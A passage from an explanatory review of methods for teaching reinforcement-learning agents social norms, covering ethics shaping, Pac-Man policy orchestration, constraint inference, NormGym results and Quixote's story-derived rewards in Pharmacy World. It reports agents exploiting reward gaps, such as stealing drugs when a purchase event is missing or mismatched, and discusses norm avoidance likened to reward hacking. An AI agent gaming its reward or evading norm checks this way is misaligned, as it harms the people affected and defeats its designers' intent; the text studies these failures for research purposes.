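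The robot with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them than a robot with the task reward alone, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people in the data, who walked at random and reacted only to babies next to them. Reinforcement learning passes the value of a reward back to earlier steps, so the robot could plan a route past several crying babies. However, the robot's state contains only its own position, so it learned which squares to enter in one particular room and would need to learn again if someone moved the babies.

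The other two simulations involve a car that is faster than the traffic around it. The task reward subtracts 20 for a collision and adds 0.5 for driving straight. In one simulation, injured cats lie in some of the lanes. With ethics shaping, the car hit far fewer cats, while its score and number of collisions barely changed. In the other, confused elderly people are trapped in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their position. With ethics shaping, the car rescued many more people, but its score was slightly lower. The car learned entirely from the data that it should avoid the cats but drive through the positions of the elderly people.

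All of this data came from programs that Wu and Lin wrote to follow the desired norms, with some randomness, rather than from people. In the room, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones 95% of the time. The simulations therefore show that the method can pass on a norm already in the data. The approach also depends on ordinary recordings of people containing the right norms, which the simulations do not test.

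### Two policies for Pac-Man

Ethics shaping combines the norm and the task into one reward and trains a single policy on it. When that policy breaks a norm, it is hard to tell why. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues instead train two policies. The agent chooses between them at every step, so an observer can see which one is in control.

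The researchers use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special capsule, the player can also eat the ghosts while they are briefly "scared". Each ghost is worth 200 points, but the researchers chose to treat eating one as a norm violation. The agent is not told this norm and has to learn it from 100 demonstrations.

The first policy, called the score policy here, is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own reward. It averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 games; a game's score cannot exceed 2,170.

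The second, the norm policy, comes from inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of four events, infer the weights, and train a policy on the resulting reward. As a check, they also infer weights from games played by the score policy.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight inferred from the score policy's games (× 1,000) | Weight inferred from the norm demonstrations (× 1,000) |
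|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Winning | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

Eating a ghost is worth two-fifths of a win in the real game and two wins under the weights from the check, yet both rewards lead to nearly the same play. With the norm demonstrations, the weight for eating a ghost becomes strongly negative. The resulting norm policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points. The maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370.

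A program called the orchestrator then decides which policy to follow. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between a few options, sees the reward for the one it chose, and learns which option works best in which context. Here the options are the two policies, and the context is the distance to the nearest scared ghost, plus a constant. At each step of training, the orchestrator does the following:

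1. For each policy, it draws a plausible estimate of how well the policy would do in this context. The less it has learned about a policy, the more these estimates vary.
2. It follows the policy with the higher estimate for one step.
3. It receives a mixed reward for that step and updates its estimates for the policy it followed.

Drawing estimates at random, known as Thompson sampling, ensures that the orchestrator keeps trying a policy until it has good evidence that the other is better. The mixed reward is

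λ(r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R(s′)),

where r_R is the game's reward for the step, r_C is the reward inferred from the demonstrations, and V_R(s′) and V_C(s′) are the further rewards of each kind that the two policies expect from the next state. The designer chooses λ. At 0 only the score counts, and at 1 only the norm.

The number of ghosts eaten dropped abruptly as λ rose, from many at values up to 0.215 to almost none above 0.22. A rough calculation explains most of this. Noothigattu and colleagues rescale the inferred weights to about the size of the game's points, which makes the penalty for eating a ghost roughly 930. Eating one then yields 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which falls below zero when λ passes about 0.18. The yield is the same for every ghost, so the agent stops eating all of them at nearly the same λ. The observed threshold is a little higher, presumably because the orchestrator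 also counts later rewards.

For moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to follow the norm policy while any ghost is scared and the score policy the rest of the time. The score policy can do no harm when no ghost is scared, because the agent can eat only scared ghosts.

Switching works well here because Pac-Man can break the norm only in brief, easily recognised periods, and the researchers gave the orchestrator the feature that identifies them. A robot in a pharmacy, by contrast, could push past someone at almost any moment. The benefit was also small in this game, because the norm policy alone scored 93% of what is possible without eating ghosts, leaving about 100 points for the orchestrator to gain. Switching should help more when demonstrators are careful but bad at the task.

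The researchers could instead have added the two rewards together, or mixed the norm demonstrations with recordings of high-scoring games. In a longer version of the study, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), they explain that they combined policies because this makes the agent's choices easier to interpret. They also list future work, including demonstrators who follow different versions of a norm. The demonstrations came from a program trained with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, so the norm had already been written as a number, as in Wu and Lin's simulations. To imitate human error, the trained program made a random move 3% of the time.

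Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the norm policy is not really a moral policy. Its reward includes a penalty for eating ghosts but also positive weights for dots and winning, so it mixes morality with the game. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's actions moral or immoral. Compliance with this one norm is still easy to measure, because an observer can count the ghosts the agent eats. But the mixture would matter if the norm were less obvious, because anyone who demonstrates a norm while doing a task also demonstrates the task, and inverse reinforcement learning alone does not separate the two.

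### Inferring bans from acts that nobody takes

One way to separate norms from the task reward is to hold the reward fixed and use the demonstrations only to infer what is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019) do this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by looking for actions that would have earned a high reward but that demonstrators never take.

They begin with the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. They then add a set of constraints C, each of which forbids a state, an action or a feature. If a trajectory τ breaks no constraint, its probability is

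P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

and otherwise it is zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all permitted trajectories. The task reward R is known, so the numerator stays the same whatever the constraints are. Adding a constraint removes trajectories from Z(C) and makes all the others more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any trajectory that a demonstrator actually took.

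In the pharmacy, stealing returns 12 and buying returns 8. If theft were allowed, the model would predict e⁴, or about 55, thefts for every purchase. A single purchase is therefore about 56 times as probable if theft is forbidden.

Choosing whichever constraints make the demonstrations most probable would forbid everything that no demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time. At each step they add the constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and they stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. Choosing constraints one by one may miss the best combination, but they prove that it always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

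The evidence that a shortcut is banned is stronger when demonstrators had more chances to take it and didn't. Suppose researchers record 20 visits to a pharmacy, and nobody takes any of the shortcuts below. Suppose also that half of the customers who had the chance to take each shortcut would have done so if they cared only about the task reward. Each chance that a customer passes up then doubles the evidence for a ban.

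| Shortcut | Opportunities in 20 visits | How many times as probable the behaviour is if the shortcut is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing in front of someone | 20 | about 1,000,000 |
| Taking medicine from an unattended counter | 2 | 4 |
| Walking out with medicine during a power cut | 0 | 1 |

If the designer had initially thought that one shortcut in ten is forbidden, a factor of 4 would raise the probability that taking medicine from an unattended counter is forbidden from 10% to only 31%. The recordings contain no evidence about power cuts. Many serious norms concern situations like these, which rarely occur during recording.

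Demonstrations also give little evidence about whether an act is forbidden if the demonstrators had no reason to do it. In one test, Scobee and Sastry generated 100 trajectories from the bottom left to the bottom right corner of a 9-by-9 grid. The method identified several constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so demonstrators would rarely make it even if it were allowed. Missing the ban is harmless while the agent has the same task as the demonstrators, but if it later has to reach a goal at the top left, it will make the forbidden move.

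They also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The researchers had already learned a task reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method detected an obstacle in the middle and forbade enough of its squares to make walking through it unlikely, but it also forbade three free squares.

Such errors can arise whenever people avoid something for another reason. If customers never use a faster self-service machine because they haven't noticed it, the method may infer that using it is forbidden. The method can just as easily miss a real norm, because a constraint must fit every demonstration. If one customer in 10,000 steals, the method can no longer infer a ban on theft, whereas a learned penalty would only become slightly smaller. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing the requirement to fit every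 demonstration in future work.

The derivation is exact only when actions have predictable results. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to environments where the results are partly random, and also estimate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. This matters for norms about danger, because a driver who keeps well away from a cyclist may be avoiding a small chance of a collision rather than obeying a ban on that part of the road. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on Scobee and Sastry's method.

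### Norms written by hand

A designer who can state a norm does not need someone to demonstrate it in unusual conditions such as a power cut. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) write norms as short statements about roles, actions and objects, such as "a buyer must pay with cash" or "paying must take place in front of a cash register". A set of these statements makes up an "institution", such as a shop. A separate list connects the institution to a particular place by specifying which robot is the buyer, which of its behaviours counts as paying and which object is the register. A designer can reuse the same norms in another shop by writing a new list.

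Each norm has a formal definition, so a program can check whether the robot's trajectory fulfils the norm, violates it or has so far done neither, and give the robot a norm reward automatically. The third category is useful for norms about order. For example, if customers must pay before they leave, someone still looking at the shelves has neither kept the rule nor broken it.

The definitions have to be precise because the agent is rewarded for whatever they literally require. In the simplest version of "must", the buyer fulfils the norm by starting the paying behaviour once, even if the payment fails. This version also ignores the object, so "must pay with cash" does not require cash. Tomic and colleagues define a stricter version that does, and suggest that in more demanding settings one could also check whether the behaviour was carried out successfully.

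The ban on eating ghosts is simple enough to write as one rule, which is more direct than conveying it through 100 demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a "vegan" Pac-Man that obeys rules written in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A theorem prover checks whether the agent's actions comply. When the study replaces the direct ban with a more general duty of benevolence, from which the ban follows, the agent behaves the same way.

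Rules also need exceptions, which Alcaraz tries to handle in his doctoral thesis of March 2026. His system, named π-NoCCHIO after Pinocchio, pairs a reinforcement-learning agent with advisers who act as its conscience, like Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each can put forward arguments for or against applying a norm in the current situation, and some arguments defeat others. For example, a ban on speeding might lapse because a passenger is seriously ill, but apply again because the road is icy. A logical procedure determines which arguments survive and whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns from the result.

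Writing all these arguments by hand would be laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. The extracted arguments help determine when a norm applies, and people can read and correct them. Examples have a more limited role here than in the Pac-Man study, because the agent does not have to infer the whole norm from behaviour.

An agent can still deliberately make a norm stop applying, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. He compares it to reward hacking and considers it a serious problem for his own normative agents and for others in the literature. The systems above are also vulnerable to it. An orchestrator that switches to the norm policy only when it detects a scared ghost gives no protection if the agent can prevent the detection. A hard constraint on entering the area behind a counter does not stop a robot from getting a customer to reach over instead.

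### Learning a community's norms on arrival

All these systems receive their norms, or the data containing them, before they start work. A robot that moves to a new care home would have to learn that home's unwritten rules from the people there. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current AI models can do this.

A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or clothes shop, with a task such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The place has a hidden norm that the other characters mostly follow. There are 50 norms, covering where people may go, how they may move, how they queue and who may use which seats or doors. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary, such as requiring a queue to zigzag, so that a model cannot recall them from its training. Nothing prevents anyone from breaking the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on the offender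 for one step.

The newcomer has 200 steps to explore and work out the norm. It then carries its final belief, stated in words, into new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it completes the task without breaking the norm.

| | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
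| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The other four language models, all smaller, succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The main difficulty is discovering the norm. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% on the task itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate doubled when the researchers told it the norm. People reached 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the problems can be solved rather than how well a typical person does.

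Li and colleagues also trained two designs of conventional reinforcement-learning agent from scratch for a million steps, with a separate agent for each norm. The better design succeeded in 12.7% of episodes. Agents of the other design learned to complete every task when trained without penalties for violations and collisions, so the norms, rather than the tasks, made learning difficult.

The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs about the norm improved less after they saw someone else receive a red cross, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw them come closer 173 times without penalty, and any one of those moves should have refuted the belief, but it abandoned the belief only after its own next violation. Most human participants said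 they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

This is a serious weakness for learning from demonstrations, because these show almost only other people behaving acceptably. An agent that learns only from its own violations has to break each norm at least once to learn it. Breaking a norm about which chair to sit in does little damage, but people would not want a robot to learn about theft by stealing.

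Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other characters' actions were permitted, then tested it on norms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely changed its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might benefit more. Real communities would also be harder to learn from than NormGym, where norms never change and every violation brings an immediate, visible penalty. A person who dislikes what a robot has done may say nothing.

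## Pharmacy World and the reward built from stories

Quixote, a system that Harrison and Riedl introduced in 2016, turns people's written accounts of how an errand normally goes into reward. People who say nothing when a robot annoys them may still be willing to write such accounts. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain why stories might be easier to provide than demonstrations. Unlike a storyteller, a demonstrator has to know the agent's environment and often has to perform the task physically, which can be hard for elderly or disabled people. But storytellers who know nothing about the agent will leave out steps that seem obvious and mention events that the agent can't bring about.

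### Turning stories into a tree

Quixote works in five steps:

1. It cleans the stories by grouping sentences that describe the same event, learning which orders the events can come in, and discarding sentences that fit no group.
2. It merges the cleaned stories into a trajectory tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one acceptable version of the story.
3. It matches events in the tree with actions or states in the agent's environment, either through a list that a person writes or through a program that compares wording.
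4. It adds the agent's place in the tree to the agent's state, and rewards each action that moves the agent further along a path.
5. It trains the agent on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The cleaned stories take the form of a plot graph. *Towards Learning From Stories*, an earlier workshop paper (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), defines a plot graph as a set of events with rules about their order. Some events must come before others, some cannot occur in the same story, and some are optional. Any sequence that obeys the rules counts as an acceptable story, even if nobody wrote it.

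To build the tree, Quixote takes one story at a time and starts at the root. For each event, it checks whether the current node already has a child for that event. If so, it moves to that child, and if not, it adds one. Suppose there are only three stories:

- Leave home, get a prescription, withdraw money, buy the strong drug, go home.
- Leave home, withdraw money, get a prescription, buy the strong drug, go home.
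- Leave home, withdraw money, buy the weak drug, go home.

The first story adds five nodes. The second shares "leave home" with the first and adds four. The third shares "leave home" and "withdraw money" with the second and adds two, so the tree has 11 nodes for 14 events. Stories share nodes only until they first differ, which is why "buy the strong drug" appears at two nodes, one for each order of the earlier errands. An agent's node therefore identifies everything it has done in the story so far.

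### How much each event is worth

Harrison and Riedl give an event more reward if more stories contain it, on the assumption that writers leave out what matters less. If N is the number of stories, n of them contain the event, and b is a base reward that the designer chooses, the reward for completing the event is

r = b × n / N.

In Pharmacy World, the test environment, b is 10. Every step that does not advance the story gives a reward of −1. The three stories above produce the following rewards.

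| Event | Stories that contain it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave home | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Withdraw money | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Go home | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Get a prescription | 2 of 3 | 6.7 |
| Buy the strong drug | 2 of 3 | 6.7 |
| Buy the weak drug | 1 of 3 | 3.3 |

Either story with the strong drug is worth 43.3 and the story with the weak drug is worth 33.3, before subtracting the penalty for the steps in between. An agent that maximises this reward will get a prescription unless doing so takes more than ten extra steps. Both orders of the errands are worth the same, so the agent chooses the one that needs less walking.

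This reward has no specific penalty for theft. Stealing in Pharmacy World gets a reward of −1, the same as a step across the room, although Georgia Tech's announcement describes Quixote's reward signal as reinforcing some behaviours and punishing others. The agent avoids theft only because buying earns a higher reward.

Harrison and colleagues know of no general method for choosing the base reward. They used 10 because it worked in Pharmacy World, and they expect other environments to need different values.

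### Why the agent cannot collect a reward twice

Stories contain many events that an agent could repeat, such as entering a building. If every entry earned a reward, the agent could go in and out forever, like the robot that kept rejoining the queue.

The tree prevents the agent from collecting rewards endlessly by re-entering the pharmacy. Entering the pharmacy earns a reward only when "go to the pharmacy" is a child of the agent's current node. The agent then moves to that child, where the next reward is for buying the drug, and entering the building again brings a penalty of 1, like any other step. Each reward moves the agent one node deeper and it never moves back up, so the number of rewards in an episode cannot exceed the number of events in the longest story.

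Potential-based shaping also prevents loops, but unlike Quixote, it can't stop a theft. In Quixote, the agent keeps each reward, so a purchase and a theft can earn different totals.

The tree can also represent norms that depend on past events. Each node stands for a whole history, so an agent whose state includes its current node can learn to act differently before and after paying.

The drawback is a larger learning problem. Pharmacy World's tree has 827 nodes, so each situation in the environment can have up to 827 versions, and the agent has to explore each branch. Harrison and colleagues accept the longer training because Quixote has to run only once for each environment.

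### A space of behaviour instead of a model to copy

Harrison and Riedl argue that Quixote solves a different problem from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would reproduce the examples. Quixote uses the stories to define a space of acceptable behaviour, and anything within that space is allowed. Harrison and Riedl do not consider every story optimal or expect the agent to act out each one.

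Suppose nine writers in ten get the prescription before going to the bank. A maximum-entropy model with a feature for the order of these errands would fit its weights so that the agent gets the prescription first 90% of the time. Quixote's agent goes to the bank first whenever that route is shorter, because the tree contains both orders and the reward for each event is the same in either. This seems right for norms, since most people would not mind which errand a robot does first, and a robot in a town with a different layout should be free to take a different route.

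The agent may also leave the stories altogether. Harrison and Riedl want this to be possible in extreme situations, or when it gets the agent to its goal more efficiently. This is useful if, for example, the usual door is locked and no story mentions another. But the agent can also reach its goal efficiently by leaving the stories and robbing the pharmacy. The tree defines what is acceptable, but the agent stays within it only as long as the reward for doing so is large enough.

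The reward also favours some acceptable stories over others. An event that appears in 40% of stories earns 4, so an agent that must take one extra step beforehand gains a net 3 and will include the event even though most writers left it out. More generally, the reward favours long stories full of common events over short ones, although the tree contains both.

This method treats behaviour as acceptable if it is similar to the behaviour in the stories. In *Learning From Stories* (a separate paper from the similarly titled one with Banerjee), Harrison and Riedl (2016) used Quixote to train virtual characters to act out a bank robbery, because the stories they had collected were about bank robberies. That was a sensible aim for a video game, but it also shows that whether the agent learns to pay or to threaten a teller with a gun depends on which stories are chosen.

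### The world and its stories

Pharmacy World is a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to return home with a strong or a weak drug, preferably the strong one. The weak drug costs money, and the strong drug requires money and a prescription. To get a prescription, the agent has to be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination has a 25% chance of failing. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drug so that an agent without a prescription could still finish the task without stealing.

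The agent can get money by asking the bank teller and then withdrawing it, and it can get drugs by asking the pharmacist and then buying them. It can also just take either one, which saves one action.

Harrison and colleagues describe writing 213 stories by hand rather than collecting them from the public. The stories gave a tree of 827 nodes. There were 213 because, according to the earlier workshop paper, Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph of 13 events by hand, and it generates 213 different sequences. They skipped the cleaning step because Riedl and other colleagues had already evaluated it, and because skipping it let them test the new parts of the system separately.

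This choice affects the weights. The share of crowdsourced stories that contain an event is some evidence of how important people think it is, but when stories are generated from a graph, the share depends on how many sequences the graph allows. In the three-story example, buying the strong drug earns twice the reward of buying the weak one only because the prescription can come either before or after the visit to the bank. The experiment therefore does not test whether frequency in human stories is a good measure of importance.

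Harrison and colleagues also matched the events to actions by hand. The one awkward case was getting or not getting a prescription, which is an outcome the agent cannot choose. They attached both events to the examination, so a failed examination also advances the story and earns a reward.

### Training and the three routes

The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the estimate changes as follows:

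Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. α is 0.5, so each update moves the estimate halfway to its new target, and γ is 1, so future rewards are not discounted. At first the agent explored with probability 0.8, choosing a random action instead of the best one it knew. This probability fell gradually over 200,000 episodes, which was enough for the estimates to settle.

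The trained agent always goes to the clinic and then to the bank. Its next steps depend on the examinations. The probabilities in the table assume that the two examination results are independent.

| Examinations | Chance | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The first succeeds | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy for the strong drug, home |
| The first fails and the second succeeds | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy for the strong drug, home |
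| Both fail | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy for the weak drug, home |

In all three cases the agent asks the teller for the money and pays for the drug, and its route matches one of the 213 stories. The result shows that the reward works as intended when every event has a correct match. It is weaker evidence that the agent behaves well by human standards, because Harrison and colleagues checked its behaviour against the same stories they had used to build its reward.

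### What human judges thought

Harrison and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the agent's behaviour. They showed participants replays of two agents in a graphical version of Pharmacy World and asked which was more humanlike, or whether they were equally so. One of the two was always the Quixote agent. The other was one of these:

- A baseline agent, trained for the same number of episodes with a reward only for getting home with either drug.
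- A "human" agent, which Harrison and colleagues programmed by hand. Three people unfamiliar with the research had played through each of the three cases, and the agent did what the majority of them did.

Over several weeks, 83 people made 199 comparisons online.

| Compared with | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None fails | 23 | 2 | 7 |
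| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human | None fails | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

In total, participants chose the Quixote agent in 74 of 108 comparisons and the baseline in 20. In each of the three cases, a statistical test rejected an even split between the three answers at the 5% level.

It is less clear what the participants were reacting to, because Harrison and colleagues do not describe how the baseline behaved in the replays. A reward only for getting home does not by itself favour theft. With no discount and no cost per step, stealing and buying earn the same reward, and which one the agent settles on depends on chance during training. Harrison and colleagues mention no step cost for the baseline. If the baseline did steal, participants would probably have found that odd, but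 they may equally have reacted to a strange path.

The human agent beat the Quixote agent 42 to 14, with 35 ties. When the first examination succeeds, the two agents act identically, and most of the 33 participants rated them equal. But 12 called one more humanlike, so some of the other answers in the table are probably noise too.

The two agents differ only after a failed examination. The human agent tries to get a prescription elsewhere before it does anything else. The Quixote agent goes to the bank first and then to the doctor's office, because that order is more efficient. Harrison and colleagues suggest that finishing one task before starting another, which they call conceptual locality, looks more human. They propose adding it to Quixote as a general rule.

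Crowdsourced stories might already contain this information. If most writers described going straight from one doctor to the next, more stories would follow that branch of the tree than the one that detours to the bank. But Quixote weights each event by how many stories contain it anywhere, so the weights ignore how common each order is. Rewarding a step according to the share of writers who put it next would preserve the order. It would also bring Quixote closer to inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent would have a reason to copy the most common story.

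The Quixote agent looked less human, but this may not matter for social norms. Going to the bank between two medical appointments is slightly odd and harms nobody. The participants judged how humanlike the agents were, as viewers of the animated pedestrians had done for the navigation model. They were not asked whether the behaviour was acceptable.

### When an event goes missing

In practice, some events in a story will not be matched to any of the agent's actions, either because the agent cannot do them or because a program fails to find the match. Harrison and colleagues simulated this by removing single events from the tree and retraining the agent.

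The agent still behaved acceptably in every case except three. Removing "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs" led it to steal. These are the events for which Pharmacy World offers theft as an alternative. The agent can't steal a prescription, because it has to be examined to get one, so losing a reward for that part of the story did no harm.

The three-story tree shows how much depends on a single reward. Suppose the agent is in the pharmacy with money and a prescription. It receives −1 for asking for the drug, 6.7 for buying it and 10 for arriving home, a total of 15.7 before the penalty for the walk. If it takes the drug without paying, it receives −1 and stays at the same place in the tree, because the next event there is still the purchase. Going home then doesn't advance the story, so the agent receives another −1 instead of 10. Stealing therefore totals −2, which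 is 17.7 less than buying.

Without "buy the strong drug" in the tree, the next event after the prescription is "go home", so the agent can earn that reward whether it bought the drug or stole it. Asking and buying now each carry a penalty of 1, for a total reward of 8. Taking the drug carries a single penalty of 1, for a total of 9, so the agent steals to save one step.

The tree records how far the agent has got in the story, but not how it got there. Once the purchase is missing, an honest customer and a thief are at the same node and can earn the same rewards from there. The same happens when "withdraw money" is missing. An agent could steal from the bank, walk to the pharmacy and earn the full reward for paying there with the stolen money.

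So the agent does not learn a general norm against theft. It can earn rewards for buying both drugs and still steal money if it gets no reward for withdrawing money. Riedl accepts this in a comment that appears in the forum post *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He says Quixote has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after learning from the stories it received.

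Quixote rewards acceptable acts instead of listing forbidden ones, so nobody has to foresee every shortcut. If the reward for a purchase is large enough, buying is better for the agent than robbing the till, stealing from another customer or any other alternative. But Quixote needs a reward at every point where a shortcut exists. If a writer thinks it too obvious to mention that the customer paid, the story lacks the event whose reward would prevent the theft. Cleaning can restore that event only if enough other writers mention it.

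### When buying and taking both match

A wrong match can cause the same failure. In another test, a program that compared the wording of events and actions matched "buy strong drugs" with both purchasing the drug and picking it up. In Pharmacy World, picking up the drug without first asking for it is theft. Harrison and colleagues found that the agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

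A simplified calculation shows how high that is. Suppose every story contains the purchase, so the reward is 10 times a match weight between 0 and 1 that measures how well the action fits the event. Let m_b be the weight for buying and m_t the weight for taking. Buying needs one extra step, which costs 1. Either action completes the event, so the agent moves to the same node and the later rewards are equal. It therefore buys only if

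10m_b − 1 > 10m_t,

which means that m_b has to exceed m_t by more than 0.1.

If the weights are 0.9 for buying and 0.7 for taking, buying yields 8 and taking yields 7, so the agent buys. If the weight for taking is 0.85 instead, taking yields 8.5 and the agent steals, even though the program correctly rated buying as the better match.

In general, with base reward b, a share p of the stories containing the event, and k extra steps that each cost 1, the required gap is

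m_b − m_t > k / (b × p).

If only half the stories contain the purchase, the gap has to exceed 0.2. If buying also takes three extra steps, the gap has to exceed 0.6. Few programs that compare wording would separate "purchase" from "pick up" by that much, because in everyday English people "pick up" a prescription they have paid for.

A larger base reward reduces the required gap. With a base of 100, the first example needs a gap of only 0.01. But no base reward helps if the program scores taking at least as high a match as buying, because stealing then earns at least as much and saves a step. A larger base also gives the agent more incentive to complete every other event, including optional ones that take it far out of its way.

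Harrison and colleagues conclude that the designer has to tune the reward precisely wherever an action has an unacceptable alternative. The designer then has to do part of the work that the stories were supposed to save. To know where to tune, the designer has to notice that one of the matched actions is theft, and could then delete the match instead. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes a correct ethical reward, and a reward for picking up the drug is not correct.

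### The missing queue

In the best-known example of what Quixote does, described in Georgia Tech's announcement, a robot receives a reward for waiting patiently in line and paying for a prescription. *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats's article for *Discover* magazine, describes a similar sequence, in which the system stands in line, hands over the prescription and pays the cashier.

The plot graph for Pharmacy World contains no queue. Its 13 events cover leaving home, returning, going to each of the four other buildings, getting or failing to get a prescription at each of the two medical buildings, withdrawing money, and buying either drug. The only people Harrison and colleagues mention in the grid are staff, such as the bank teller and the pharmacist, so the agent has nobody to push in front of.

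The bank robbery environment has no queue either. It has three kinds of character (a robber, a teller and the police) and two places, inside and outside the bank. Harrison and Riedl list types of action such as moving, handing things over, shooting and pressing the alarm, but not waiting for a turn.

Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, built a plot graph from 60 stories people wrote about a bank robbery. One of its 31 events is "John waits in line", where John is the robber. Harrison and Riedl later trained their characters on a collection of 60 stories about the same robber and teller. An event with no corresponding action is dropped from the tree, so the virtual John would not have been rewarded for waiting even if he had waited in every story.

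Keats also reports that the pharmacy stories were crowdsourced, that Riedl claimed more than 90% success, and that the system learned to steal medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. None of this matches the Pharmacy World experiments that Harrison and colleagues describe. Their stories were handmade, they report no such success rate, and their agent can always afford the weak drug. Keats may be reporting on later work, but he does not describe a set-up against which to check the claims.

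A queue would be a harder test than anything in Pharmacy World, where honesty takes one extra action at the bank and one at the pharmacy. A longer queue adds to the penalty for waiting, but the reward for waiting stays the same. Suppose half the stories mention waiting in line, so that it earns 5, and the other half leave it out as too obvious. The tree then contains a branch that leads straight to the purchase, and an agent that pushes in can still earn every later reward. If each customer ahead takes one step to serve, and the agent receives −1 on every step except the last, when it receives its 5, then waiting behind n customers yields 5 − (n − 1), while pushing in yields −1. The agent waits behind six or fewer customers, is indifferent at seven and pushes in at eight or more.

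How the event is matched to the agent's actions would also matter. If "waits in line" matches the action of joining the queue, the agent receives the reward as soon as it joins. The tree stops it from stepping out and joining again for a second reward, but not from walking straight to the counter.

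## Matching story events to an agent's actions

Pharmacy World's plot graph was drawn and its events matched to actions by hand. If the stories come from the public instead, a program has to find the events in sentences that differ in wording and detail, then map those events to actions the agent can take (the event correspondence). A mistake in either step changes what the agent is rewarded for.

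### Turning sentences into events

Quixote takes its cleaning step from Scheherazade, a story-generating system that Li and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech. Writing a model of a social situation by hand takes a lot of work. *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues) mentions a simple model of restaurant behaviour that has 87 rules and a game about a prom that has 5,000. Scheherazade instead learns a plot graph from short stories that people write for pay.

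*Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence* (Li, 2015), a doctoral thesis on the system, describes how the stories are collected. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a one-line description of a situation and write 10 to 20 sentences about everything that happens in it. Each sentence must be in the past tense, with only one verb and with names instead of pronouns, so that a program can parse it more easily. Each story costs between $0.60 and $1, and 60 to 80 stories are enough to build a graph of 40 to 50 events. Li collected stories about nine situations, including buying medicine at a pharmacy, proposing marriage and robbing a bank.

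Different writers describe the same event in different words. One robber "pulled out his gun" and another "showed Sally a gun". Scheherazade groups such sentences as follows:

1. A parser breaks each sentence into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as the verb "handed" and its object "note".
2. The program compares every two sentences by matching word pairs of the same grammatical type. It scores how close the words are in meaning with WordNet, a database that organises words by their meanings, and gives more weight to pairs near the main verb.
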